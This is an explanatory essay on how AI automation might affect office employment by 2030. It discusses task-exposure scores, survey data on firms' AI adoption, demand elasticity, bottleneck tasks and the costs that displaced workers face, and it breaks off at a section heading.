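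The choice of 0.5 also strongly affects how many workers count as exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated how many Americans work in occupations that score above one half. The count is 5.5 million if software that nobody has built yet earns a task no credit, 36.2 million at half credit and 74.1 million at full credit. They point out that no data can settle the right amount of credit, because it depends on how much of a possible future one wants to count as present exposure. Most of the workers in the two higher counts are therefore included only because of tasks for which a firm would first have to buy or build something.

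The ratings also depend heavily on which model gives them and how it is set. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the exercise with the same instructions and three newer models. Average exposure differed between the models by a factor of 3.6, and the differences were largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which changing only the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words changed more than a fifth of the labels.

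When the three researchers gave seven models news reports and research papers to consult, and had them identify which part of each task takes the most time, some occupations' scores changed a lot. After adjustment to match actual use of Claude, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The broad patterns remain, with a correlation of 0.85 between the old and new scores, but a single occupation's score is a weak basis for telling people that their job is in danger.

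### Observed exposure

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026) tried to get closer to what people do with AI. Their measure, observed exposure, starts from records of how people use Claude and asks three things about each task. It must have an Eloundou rating of at least 0.5, it must appear often enough in work-related use, and it gets a weight a between 0.5 and 1, depending on whether people mostly get help with the task or hand it over completely. An occupation's score is

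the sum over its covered tasks of (share of working time × a).

Suppose our accountant spends 20 percent of her time matching bank accounts, which Claude users hand over completely, and 20 percent on commentary, which they only get help with. If none of her other tasks appears in the records, her occupation scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.30.

Use falls far short of what the ratings suggest is possible. For computer and mathematical occupations, the Eloundou ratings put potential exposure at 94 percent, while observed exposure is 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, followed by data entry keyers at 67 percent, and 30 percent of all workers score zero. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.22 for cognitive occupations and 0.01 for all others.

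A task counts as covered once it has turned up 100 times, or in about 0.0025 percent of the traffic that Anthropic examined. A few hundred enthusiasts can therefore make a task count for everyone in the occupation who does it, so 0.22 does not mean that AI does 22 percent of office work. The measure also undercounts AI use, because it misses work done with other companies' models and, by construction, any task that Eloundou and her co-authors rated zero.

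Korinek and colleagues correct for the first problem by estimating how often people use AI on the tasks where its use is established. Their estimate for mid-2026 is 10 percent, a judgment informed by business surveys. Multiplying the two (0.22 × 0.10) gives the share of work in cognitive occupations in which AI plays a part, roughly 2 percent.

### Why an average can mislead

All of these scores add up an occupation's tasks as if they were independent. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) summarise the recent objection that averaging treats automating half the tasks as doing half the job, which is false when one task is a bottleneck for the others or when tasks must be done in sequence.

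*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) scores tasks by legal and commercial risk as well as by AI's ability. Its example is a task with five steps, four of which AI can do perfectly, while the fifth is physical or would be legally disastrous to delegate. The average score is 0.8, but the paper's formula uses the lowest score, zero, because the firm cannot complete the task without a person. The paper then averages task scores to get a score for each occupation, which creates the same problem again. An accountant who could delegate everything except one indispensable duty would still look almost fully replaceable.

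The order of the steps also matters. Lund and colleagues describe a model by Mert Demirer and co-authors in which AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps. Suppose that closing the monthly accounts has six steps, and AI can do three of them. If the three come one after another, the accountant hands the file over once and gets it back once. If they alternate with hers, she has to pick the file up again after each one, and the firm may decide that using AI isn't worth the trouble. The average exposure score is 0.5 in both cases, so it overstates the threat to some occupations and understates it for others. OpenAI's own researchers made these scores popular, but its *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* calls exposure alone "too blunt", and adds whether a job needs a human being and how far demand grows when its product gets cheaper.

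### What American firms report

Surveys are a better guide to the fourth stage. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer questionnaire that the bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026, and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighted by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 staff counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten, the figure was 32 percent. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used AI, or 60 to 70 percent weighted by employment.

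More recent figures show little movement. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. The rate had risen much faster before that, by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The figures for the two periods are not directly comparable, because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function.

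Most of this use is shallow. Of the firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to help staff with tasks they still do. Among those that have replaced some tasks, 71 percent have replaced only a small number. Just 2 percent of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. (Only about a tenth of the businesses approached responded, although that still came to some 117,000 firms.)

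Allen reports that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their work in November 2025, up from 33 percent in August 2024. This is higher than the 18 percent figure for firms partly because large firms employ many people, and partly because, as Bonney and colleagues found, staff sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. An accountant who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot counts toward the 41 percent even if her company has not handed any work over to AI.

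### Why firms leave work with people

Some of the obstacles are financial. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT estimated the cost of building computer-vision systems for visual tasks. At the prices of the time, automation would have been cheaper than workers for tasks that made up only 23 percent of the wages US firms paid for such work. Language models should be worth using for a larger share of tasks. A vision system often had to be built for one purpose, but the same language model can write a sales letter and check an invoice, so its developer can spread the cost over millions of users. For office work, the larger expenses are connecting the model to a firm's systems and checking its output.

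Those expenses depend on the state of the firm's records. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to assess 18,797 tasks in 124 countries and looked for patterns in its explanations. Automation seemed more feasible where firms had digital records and connected systems, and less feasible where the work depended on local knowledge and trusted relationships. These patterns come from a model's output, not from measurements of firms, but they fit the accountant's case. If her suppliers still send paper invoices and only the warehouse manager understands the stock spreadsheet, somebody must fix that first.

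Law is a harder barrier to using AI, but a narrower one than it seems. In the United States, only licensed accountants may sign an audit opinion, and anyone paid to prepare a federal tax return must sign it. In medicine, Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign in Claude's records of anyone using it to authorise prescription refills, although Eloundou and her co-authors rated that task as fully exposed, which seems right. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal constraints, required software and the need for human checks among the likely reasons for such gaps. But a licensing rule normally requires a licensed person to sign the work, not to do all of it. If AI lets one licensed accountant complete and sign work that used to take her and nine juniors, the rule protects only her job.

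Managers' trust in AI depends partly on evidence. A manager who has watched a system handle 5,000 invoices has a better idea of how often it fails than one who has only seen a demonstration. Because agents' abilities are so uneven, confidence gained this way doesn't transfer easily to other kinds of work. Clients may also want a person they can contact or hold responsible.

A department head whose pay and standing depend on the size of the department has little reason to volunteer it for automation. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, middle managers can be the most replaceable layer of a firm under certain conditions, so the people asked to carry out the change would have the most to lose from it. Hard evidence on these incentives is scarce, and chief executives can face the opposite pressure. Lund and colleagues quote Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, as saying that pressure to show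 returns on AI leads many chief executives to regard layoffs as inevitable. Some firms may therefore cut staff before the technology can do their work.

### The dynamo

The standard historical argument for slow adoption comes from economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

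Steam-powered factories ran on one large engine, which turned shafts and belts that drove all the machines. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, and could use lighter, single-storey buildings. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, forty years after the first power stations. Owners had good reason to wait, because their old factories still worked and scrapping them early would have cost more than it saved.

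Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a better model, building useful products with it, people and firms deciding to use those products, and organisations, rules and habits slowly adjusting. A model can improve in months, but they expect this adjustment to take decades because it depends on how fast people and institutions change. They particularly doubt that change will be rapid where mistakes are dangerous, because firms and regulators there insist on testing and human oversight.

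Some of their obstacles have shrunk since they wrote, because agents can now handle much longer tasks. But even with better models, people would still have to repeal licensing rules, renegotiate contracts and persuade hospitals to redesign their records. The Census figures are consistent with this argument, but also with the early part of a steep adoption curve, and a few months of survey data are too little to distinguish the two.

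### Why AI might spread faster than electricity did

The dynamo argument depends on reorganisation being difficult, and people who expect rapid automation think the comparison with AI fails on this point. A company has to arrange its work around an ordinary program, but an AI that works like a remote employee would fit into existing arrangements. It could have an email address, a login and a manager, receive the same unclear requests as everyone else, and ask questions when it got stuck. Companies that let staff work from home or send work to contractors abroad already know how to manage work remotely, so replacing a remote worker with an AI should require no new buildings and few new procedures.

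Earlier exposure scores assume that a person still coordinates the tasks AI does, and that coordinating work seemed to protect jobs such as a paralegal's. Gupta and Kumar argue that an AI agent can do the coordinating too. They imagine an agent that closes a company's monthly books at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, with one person catching the errors of fifty such agents. The firm would then have a strong reason to abolish the bookkeeper's job.

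If 80 percent quality means that a fifth of the work needs redoing, fifty agents leave ten bookkeepers' worth of corrections, and one reviewer can keep up only if fixing an entry takes a tenth of the time needed to make it. But even a firm that had to keep ten of its fifty bookkeepers would have handed over most of the work. The paper's forecasts are weaker than this example. It projects that 93 percent of the 236 occupations studied will pass a "moderate risk" threshold in the San Francisco area by 2030, but it assumes the speed of adoption instead of measuring it. Its curve for San Francisco is already above 80 percent by the end of 2026. Judges are among the occupations with the highest scores, which suggests that the method gives too little weight to legal barriers to automation.

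AI can also make its own adoption cheaper. Coding agents can write the software that connects a model to a firm's ledger, bank and invoice system, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If firms need such software before they can use AI for the work of tens of millions of exposed workers, as the gap between 5.5 and 74.1 million implies, then it matters a great deal that AI has become best at producing software. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a break with the past. Coding agents help less with a spreadsheet that only the warehouse manager understands, since someone has to find out what it means before anyone can replace it.

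The second part of the reply is that people took up chatbots very quickly. A chatbot is much quicker and cheaper to try than electricity was for a factory owner in 1890, and by late 2025 two in five American workers were using generative AI for work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users hides how little they use it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. That survey is more than two years old, and its range happens to include the 2 percent derived above for cognitive work in mid-2026. Quick uptake shows that access is not an obstacle, but it is much weaker evidence that firms will hand the work over to AI.

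Finally, existing firms may not need to change, because new ones can replace them. An accounting practice founded in 2027 would have no staff to dismiss, no old software to retire and no department heads to persuade. It could employ two licensed accountants, use AI agents for everything else and undercut its rivals. Electrification offers some support for this, since industries that were expanding and building new plants electrified before those with serviceable old ones. But replacement takes time, because new firms have to win customers, and many companies keep the same accountant for years to avoid the nuisance of changing. To take over a tenth of the market by May 2030, entrants would have to win about 3 percent of it every year, starting now. They might have a larger effect by frightening established firms into copying them.

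### What a five-year limit requires

Almost all of these obstacles are temporary, so the deadline matters. Over thirty years, old systems wear out, managers retire and legislatures rewrite rules. The five years Amodei spoke of end in May 2030, and by then a company may have replaced its accounting system only once.

Mass unemployment would take lasting job loss for about a tenth of cognitive workers. Suppose, as the simplest case, that this means AI doing a tenth of cognitive work with no person involved. AI now has a part in about 2 percent of that work, and Korinek and colleagues report that around half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation rather than help, so the share AI does alone is roughly 1 percent. To reach 10 percent between mid-2026 and May 2030, that share would have to double a little over three times, or about once every 14 months.

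Firms' use of AI grew at nearly that rate in the year to September 2025, rising 68 percent, which implies a doubling every 16 months. But growth would have to continue at the required pace for almost four years, and it would have to be of a different kind. Most large employers in finance, information and professional services have already adopted AI. The increase would have to come from firms that now use it to help staff in two or three functions and would have to start giving it whole processes to run.

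That seems plausible for some occupations, such as customer service, bookkeeping and programming, where the records are digital, the results are easy to check and few rules require a person to do the work. It seems unlikely for most office work. The second premise is therefore doubtful for cognitive work in general by 2030, but much less doubtful for a tenth of it. The number of jobs lost from automating that tenth would also depend on how far employers used the saved hours to produce more.

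## When automating part of a job adds or removes jobs

If AI takes over half of the work that bookkeepers do, half as many bookkeepers could do the same work as before, or all of them could do twice as much. The third premise in the case for mass unemployment is that employers will mostly choose the smaller staff. Their choice depends above all on how much more bookkeeping customers buy when it gets cheaper.

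### Employment and the price of the product

The number of people in an occupation is the amount they produce multiplied by the labour each unit takes. Automation reduces the labour per unit, but it usually also lowers the price, so customers buy more. The price elasticity of demand, written e below, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

In the simplest case, wages are a firm's only cost, AI does a share s of the labour time at negligible cost, and competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to its customers. Then:

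1. The labour per unit falls to (1 − s) times its old level.
2. The price falls in step, also to (1 − s) times its old level.
3. The quantity that customers buy rises to (1 − s)^(−e) times its old level.

Employment is the labour per unit times the quantity, so it becomes

(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

times what it was. Suppose AI does half the work and the price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 41 percent, and the occupation keeps 71 percent of its workers. With an elasticity of 1, sales double and the number of jobs stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, sales quadruple and the occupation doubles in size. The economist James Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the same threshold: better technology adds jobs to an industry if the elasticity is above 1 and removes them if it is below.

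The table gives employment as a multiple of its old level, on the assumption that the elasticity never changes.

| Share of the work AI does | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern breaks in the last row because a product that takes no labour employs nobody, however much of it people buy. With an elasticity of 2, an occupation would grow a hundredfold while AI took over 99 percent of its work, then disappear when AI took over the last 1 percent. The hundredfold growth is unrealistic, for reasons given below, but full automation would still eliminate the jobs. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) finds the same reversal in whole economies. When machines do some steps of a complex task, demand for people to do the other steps rises, but when machines do every step, demand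 for people falls.

In practice, the price elasticity of demand usually has to be well above 1 for an occupation to keep its workers, because firms have costs other than wages. Suppose wages are 60 percent of a firm's costs and AI does half the labour. If the firm passes on all the savings, its price falls by 30 percent, compared with 50 percent if wages were its only cost, and the elasticity needed to keep everyone at work rises from 1 to about 1.9. If the firm has few competitors and keeps its price the same, sales don't rise and it needs only half its workers.

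*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation of a whole labour market, also puts the threshold higher. AI workers apply for positions alongside people and do about a third of the work whatever the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, although the formula above would predict more jobs. It rises by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 at 8, but few established products have an elasticity as high as 4. The simulation and the formula probably differ because firms in the simulation can fill their new positions with AI, whereas the formula assumes that every extra unit still needs some human work. Even at 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for more of the job losses than layoffs did, much like the sequence Axios sketched, in which firms stop opening positions before they dismiss anyone.

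### Why demand runs out

The elasticity of demand is unlikely to stay constant through a very large fall in price. Bessen attributes this to people having many uses for a product and valuing them differently. Someone will pay a great deal for a first set of clothes, but will buy cloth for curtains only if it is cheap. While the price is high, most uses are too expensive, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once the price is low, people already buy the product for nearly everything they want it for, and a further cut adds little.

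Demand for accounts follows much the same pattern. A small company will pay almost any price for the annual accounts that the tax authorities require. If accounting were cheaper, it might also buy monthly reports, and if it were cheaper still, a weekly forecast. It would probably have little use for an hourly forecast at any price.

Bessen estimated how the price elasticity of demand changed in three American industries. For cotton cloth it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He used the fitted demand curves to predict employment in each industry quite accurately, through long periods of growth and then decline. But the type of curve he fitted requires elasticity to fall as the price falls, so the estimates are better evidence about when demand stopped responding much to price than about whether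 it had to.

Another curve from the same paper makes the consequences easy to calculate. On it, the elasticity is proportional to the price, so that it halves when the price halves. If e is now the elasticity at the start, employment becomes

(1 − s) × exp(e × s)

times its old level, where exp is the exponential function. Starting from an elasticity of 2, employment is 36 percent higher when AI does half the work. When AI does 90 percent, employment is 40 percent below where it started, compared with the tenfold increase in the table. Sales can never exceed 7.4 times their old level, even if the product is free. An occupation on this curve grows while AI takes over the first half of its work and then loses more than half its people while AI takes over the next 40 percent.

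Bessen points out that if demand is elastic and AI does only part of the work, faster progress creates jobs faster. But faster progress also means that demand stops being elastic sooner. Bessen limited his analysis to 10 or 20 years, partly because he expected markets to become saturated after that. If AI cuts costs as quickly as the developers expect, saturation could happen much earlier.

Nobody has good estimates of the elasticity of demand for most office work, but it probably varies widely between occupations. A firm with 200 employees needs 200 payslips a month whether payroll costs $20 a head or 20 cents. Insurers process as many claims as their customers make. In cases like these, something outside the occupation fixes the volume of work, and the work is such a small part of the firm's total costs that making it cheaper barely affects how much the firm sells. Companies do, however,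 want far more software than they can afford to have people write. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that job postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations, which is at least consistent with elastic demand.

Payroll clerks and data entry keyers were also among the occupations that Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored as easiest for AI to learn. This is probably no coincidence, because a task with a clear definition and a checkable result often involves processing a fixed flow of records. If so, the third premise is most likely to hold for the work that AI will master first.

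### The Jevons paradox

People who expect AI to add office jobs often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that as steam engines got more work out of each ton of coal, Britain burned more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. In April 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applied the idea to AI, with labour in place of coal. According to Fortune (2026), Slok expects cheaper professional work to increase demand for it so much that the number of workers rises, which he calls the "Jevons employment effect".

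The Jevons paradox occurs only when demand is elastic. Anyone who applies it to an occupation assumes that demand for that occupation's work has an elasticity above 1, and needs evidence for that.

The analogy also depends on the engines' need for coal. If engineers had switched them to oil, cheaper steam power would not have helped coal miners, however many factories bought it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for the paradox to apply to labour: demand must respond strongly to price, and it must be hard to substitute technology for the workers' skills. Most of the public argument concerns the first condition. If AI is a general substitute for human labour, as Amodei describes it, the second condition fails.

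### Bottleneck tasks

In the formula, an hour of work counts the same whatever task it is spent on. But real jobs contain bottleneck tasks, which people must still do and which limit how much anyone can produce. An accountant with software that prepares reports instantly can still serve only as many clients as she has time to talk to.

Economists often model this dependence with an idea from Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other components worked. In Kremer's model, a product's value is the value of a perfect one multiplied by the quality of every step. A quality of 0.9 at one step means that the product keeps 90 percent of its value on average.

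If nine steps of a ten-step product have a quality of 0.9, improving the tenth from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 4 percent of the full value. If machines raise those nine steps to 0.99, the same improvement adds about 9 percent. Better machines therefore make a good worker at the remaining step more valuable. Autor had applied this reasoning to automation by 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022).

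Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker has a fixed number of hours, so a machine that takes over one task leaves more time for the others. They call this focus. The economist Alex Imas goes through their model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Suppose a job has two tasks, and a worker spends half the day on each and achieves a quality of 1 on both, so output is 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task with a quality of 1, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and reach a quality of 2, which doubles output. Even a machine with a quality of only 0.6 raises output, to 1.2. Output falls only if the machine is less than half as good as the worker was.

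In this model, automation can raise the worker's pay, and an average exposure score overstates the risk to the job. The model's weak point is its assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to the time spent. An accountant who spends twice as long on the commentary to a set of accounts will probably improve it only a little. The rest of her freed time is useful only if she can take on more clients, so her employer again needs customers who will buy more.

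### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The tasks that remain also determine who can do the job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Both did a lot of routine work that software could take over. For accounting clerks, much of this was the easier part of the job, such as basic bookkeeping, which left them solving problems. For inventory clerks, it was the harder part, such as checking stock against records and computing prices, which left them mostly counting stock and filling shelves.

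When automation removes a job's easy tasks, fewer people are qualified to do the rest, so pay rises and employment shrinks. Average real pay for accounting clerks rose from about $13 to $18 an hour while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. When automation removes the expert tasks, more people can enter the occupation and pay falls. Inventory clerks' pay fell from about $14 to $12 an hour, and their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of satellite navigation, which made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets unnecessary and led to lower wages and many more drivers.

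Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured a task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, and compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. But occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink, however expert those tasks were. Automating expert work can therefore bring more people into a job only if enough of the job is left. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the accounting clerks' case may have another explanation, which is that better software satisfied the demand for their work.

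If AI takes over the drafting and checking that junior staff do and leaves judgment to their seniors, the result should resemble what happened to accounting clerks, with fewer people earning better pay and beginners shut out. That is close to what Amodei fears for entry-level jobs. If AI instead writes the contract and leaves someone to collect documents and reassure the client, the occupation could grow while the lawyers in it lose much of their income.

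### The remaining 10 percent

In May 2026, Amodei suggested that people could fill their day with the last 10 percent of a job, which would make them about ten times as productive. According to Lichtenberg, he was drawing on Imas and Slok. The arithmetic is right, since a worker can get through ten times as many cases if AI does nine tenths of the work in no time. This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Amodei also mentioned, by which the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole.

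In Imas's example, ten workers make ten calculators a day. If each worker becomes ten times as productive and customers still want ten calculators, nine workers lose their jobs. If customers want thirty, seven do. All ten workers keep their jobs only if customers buy a hundred calculators, ten times as many as before.

For sales to grow tenfold in the simplest case above, the elasticity of demand has to stay at 1 while the price falls by 90 percent. If wages are 60 percent of costs, the price falls by only 54 percent, and the elasticity has to be about 3. On the curve where demand runs out, the elasticity has to start at about 2.6 even if wages are the only cost. If the change took five years, sales would have to grow by 58 percent a year to keep employment level. Customers need time to discover new uses for a cheaper service, so a fast transition could eliminate jobs that a slow one would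 have saved.

Some software work might meet these conditions, and so might legal advice, since many people with a legal problem now go without a lawyer. Tax preparation and payroll will not, because customers would not need ten times as many tax returns or payroll runs. In most office occupations, sales would probably grow, but less than tenfold, so employment would fall, but by less than 90 percent. Amodei's argument gives reason to expect smaller job losses in these occupations, but little reason to expect none.

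Amodei also said that companies can choose to do the same with fewer resources or, with creativity, do more with the same resources. A single company has more of this choice than an industry does. An accounting firm that cuts its prices can grow by taking clients from its rivals and may hire more accountants, even as the number of accountants in the country falls.

### When AI can do the last tenth too

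Even if demand grew tenfold, firms would have much more reason to automate the 10 percent of the work that people still did. Imas compares two firms that could each pay $10 million to automate a task. In one, workers would still have 19 other tasks to do, so the firm would save little. In the other, it is the only task left, so the firm would save all of the workers' pay.

Developers face the same incentive. In the earlier example of an occupation of 50,000 people with a yearly wage bill of $3 billion, a task that takes a tenth of their time accounts for $300 million of that bill. Once AI does everything else and demand has grown enough to keep all 50,000 at work, the task accounts for the full $3 billion, so the reward for automating it is ten times larger. An occupation could therefore grow, with rising pay, for several years and then collapse quickly.

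The last tasks will probably be hard to automate, because they are the ones AI has failed at and many will rest on knowledge that nobody has written down. The journalist Ian Leslie (2025), in *5 Reasons There Won't Be an AI Jobs Apocalypse*, gives the example of sensing that a client is asking the wrong question. McCrory observed in July 2026, as Lichtenberg reported, that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US government's database. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation.

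That record mostly concerns machines built for particular tasks, however, so it is a weaker guide to a technology whose developers intend it to do all of them. People may also lose the last remaining task to AI even if they are better at it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm can save money by giving AI a step that people do better, if AI does the steps on both sides and passing the work back and forth costs more than the loss of quality. The paper also finds that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones. People are therefore more likely to lose a small task in the middle of an automated process than one at the end.

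This part of the case for mass unemployment depends more than any other on whether automation is complete or nearly complete. If people still do a tenth of the work, employment could rise or fall, depending on demand. If AI can do all of it more cheaply, higher demand only creates more work for AI. By 2030, AI is much more likely to be able to do most computer-based tasks than all of them.

### When clients want a person

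Clients may want a person even for work that AI does equally well. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists consumer preferences and regulation among the limits on how far AI replaces labour. Firms also have a reason to use people, because AI carries a risk to their reputation that Banerjee and colleagues count among its costs. Direct evidence on how much more clients will pay for a person is scarce, but the amount of work preserved varies greatly with the reason for wanting one.

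The need for someone accountable may preserve few jobs. A company that buys an audit wants someone it can sue, and a patient wants a doctor who answers for the diagnosis. But one person can answer for a lot of work, so how many jobs this preserves depends on how closely that person has to check it. If a careful review takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, one auditor can take responsibility for ten times as many audits. Demand for audits won't grow tenfold, so fewer auditors will be needed. If the law or an insurer accepts a quick signature, even fewer will be.

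Services that depend on trust and presence take more of a person's time. Somebody planning a divorce may want an hour with a lawyer who listens, and automation doesn't shorten that hour. People also value some human performances for their own sake. Chess programs have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and people still pay to watch human champions, but the game supports few professionals.

Price affects these preferences too. Someone who would choose a human adviser at $200 over a machine at $150 may choose the machine if it costs $2. The preference for humans may also weaken as people get used to AI, or strengthen if a few dramatic AI failures make the news.

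Purely computer-based work has the least protection of this kind. Clients who receive a spreadsheet by email from someone they have never met may not know or care who prepared it. The protection is stronger in occupations that combine computer work with meetings, such as financial advice or family law. If clients insist on a person for the conversation but not for the paperwork, automation would stop at perhaps 80 or 90 percent of the job, however good AI became. Amodei's argument about the remaining 10 percent would then continue to hold, and the number of advisers would depend on how many more people wanted advice at the lower price.

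## Whether displaced office workers would find other work

If employment falls in most office occupations, unemployment stays high only if the people who would have worked in them don't find other work. The fourth premise in the case for mass unemployment is that they won't find it, or won't find it soon. Most economists reject this premise, partly because workers displaced by earlier machines, or at least their children, did find other jobs.

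### Four outcomes

Suppose that an insurance company no longer needs a claims clerk who earns $50,000 a year. Unless she finds an equally good job, one of four things happens:

- She looks for work without finding any, and is unemployed.
- She stops looking, perhaps because she is 61 and has a pension, and leaves the labour force.
- She takes a job that pays less.
- She and her colleagues all keep their jobs, but each of them works fewer hours.

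The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, so it could stay near 5 percent even if office workers lost a great deal of income.

Whether an office worker ends up unemployed or badly paid depends largely on how easily pay can fall. Suppose AI reduces the value of her work to $35,000 a year. Her employer could profitably keep her at $34,000 but not at her current $50,000. Korinek and colleagues note that employers reset the pay of existing staff only about once a year and rarely cut the dollar amount. If her employer freezes her pay while prices rise by 3 percent a year, its real value takes about 12 years to fall to $35,000, so dismissal is more likely. Pay for new hires is much more flexible, so her next employer can offer the lower figure at once.

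Korinek and colleagues reran their most disruptive scenario with the same technology but different speeds of pay adjustment. When cognitive workers' pay can fall immediately, it drops 42 percent below its level without AI, and their unemployment is barely higher than usual. When pay adjusts so slowly that half the adjustment is still to come after seven years, pay holds up, but about one cognitive worker in four is unemployed.

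Benefits also affect whether displaced workers keep looking for work. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models leaving the labour force as a choice. A displaced worker compares what she can expect from retraining and searching with what she would have on a pension or disability benefit. The longer she must wait for a new job and the less it will pay, the more likely she is to stop looking. Unemployment benefits discourage people from giving up the search, because claimants normally have to keep looking. Levy Yeyati cites evidence that longer benefits keep people in the labour force and barely slow their return to work. A country that extends them may therefore report higher unemployment than one where displaced workers retire early, even if both have lost the same number of jobs.

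Governments can also make a lower-paid job easier to accept through wage insurance, which covers part of the difference between a worker's old and new pay for a limited time. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) cites American evidence that wage insurance brings more people back to work and pays for itself through lower benefit spending and higher tax revenue. It also cites less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

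### Shorter hours

The average American worker worked 60 to 70 hours a week in 1870, compared with about 35 now, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* If everyone still worked 65 hours, 54 people could do the work that now employs 100. Shorter hours have therefore absorbed a large amount of labour saving without causing unemployment.

Working hours have fallen in the past, but slowly, at about 0.4 percent a year. To absorb the loss of a tenth of all work in five years, they would have to fall by about 2 percent a year, five times as fast. Rising hourly pay also helped make up for the shorter hours during that decline. A clerk whose week shrinks from 40 hours to 36 at the same hourly rate loses a tenth of her income. Employers have a reason to resist shorter hours too, since health insurance and training cost the same for a part-time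 worker as for a full-time one.

Governments can subsidise firms that keep their staff. Anthropic suggests tax credits for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. Such incentives can preserve jobs during a shock, but they can also keep unproductive firms in business, so they suit a temporary fall in demand for labour better than a permanent one.

### What losing a job costs

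Displaced workers' earnings losses last well beyond their time out of work. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs at struggling firms had long-term losses of about 25 percent of earnings a year. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over their lifetimes if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

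Summarising this research, Korinek and colleagues put the typical pay cut for people who find a new job at 10 to 20 percent, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. Experienced employees are paid partly for knowledge that is useful only in their old firm or occupation, and a new employer has no reason to pay for it.

AI would probably push people towards the worse end of that range. A claims clerk whose insurer goes bankrupt can take her skills to another insurer, but not if every insurer is automating claims. If she earned $50,000 a year and lost 15 percent of that for 20 years, she would lose $150,000 in total.

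### The lump-of-labour fallacy

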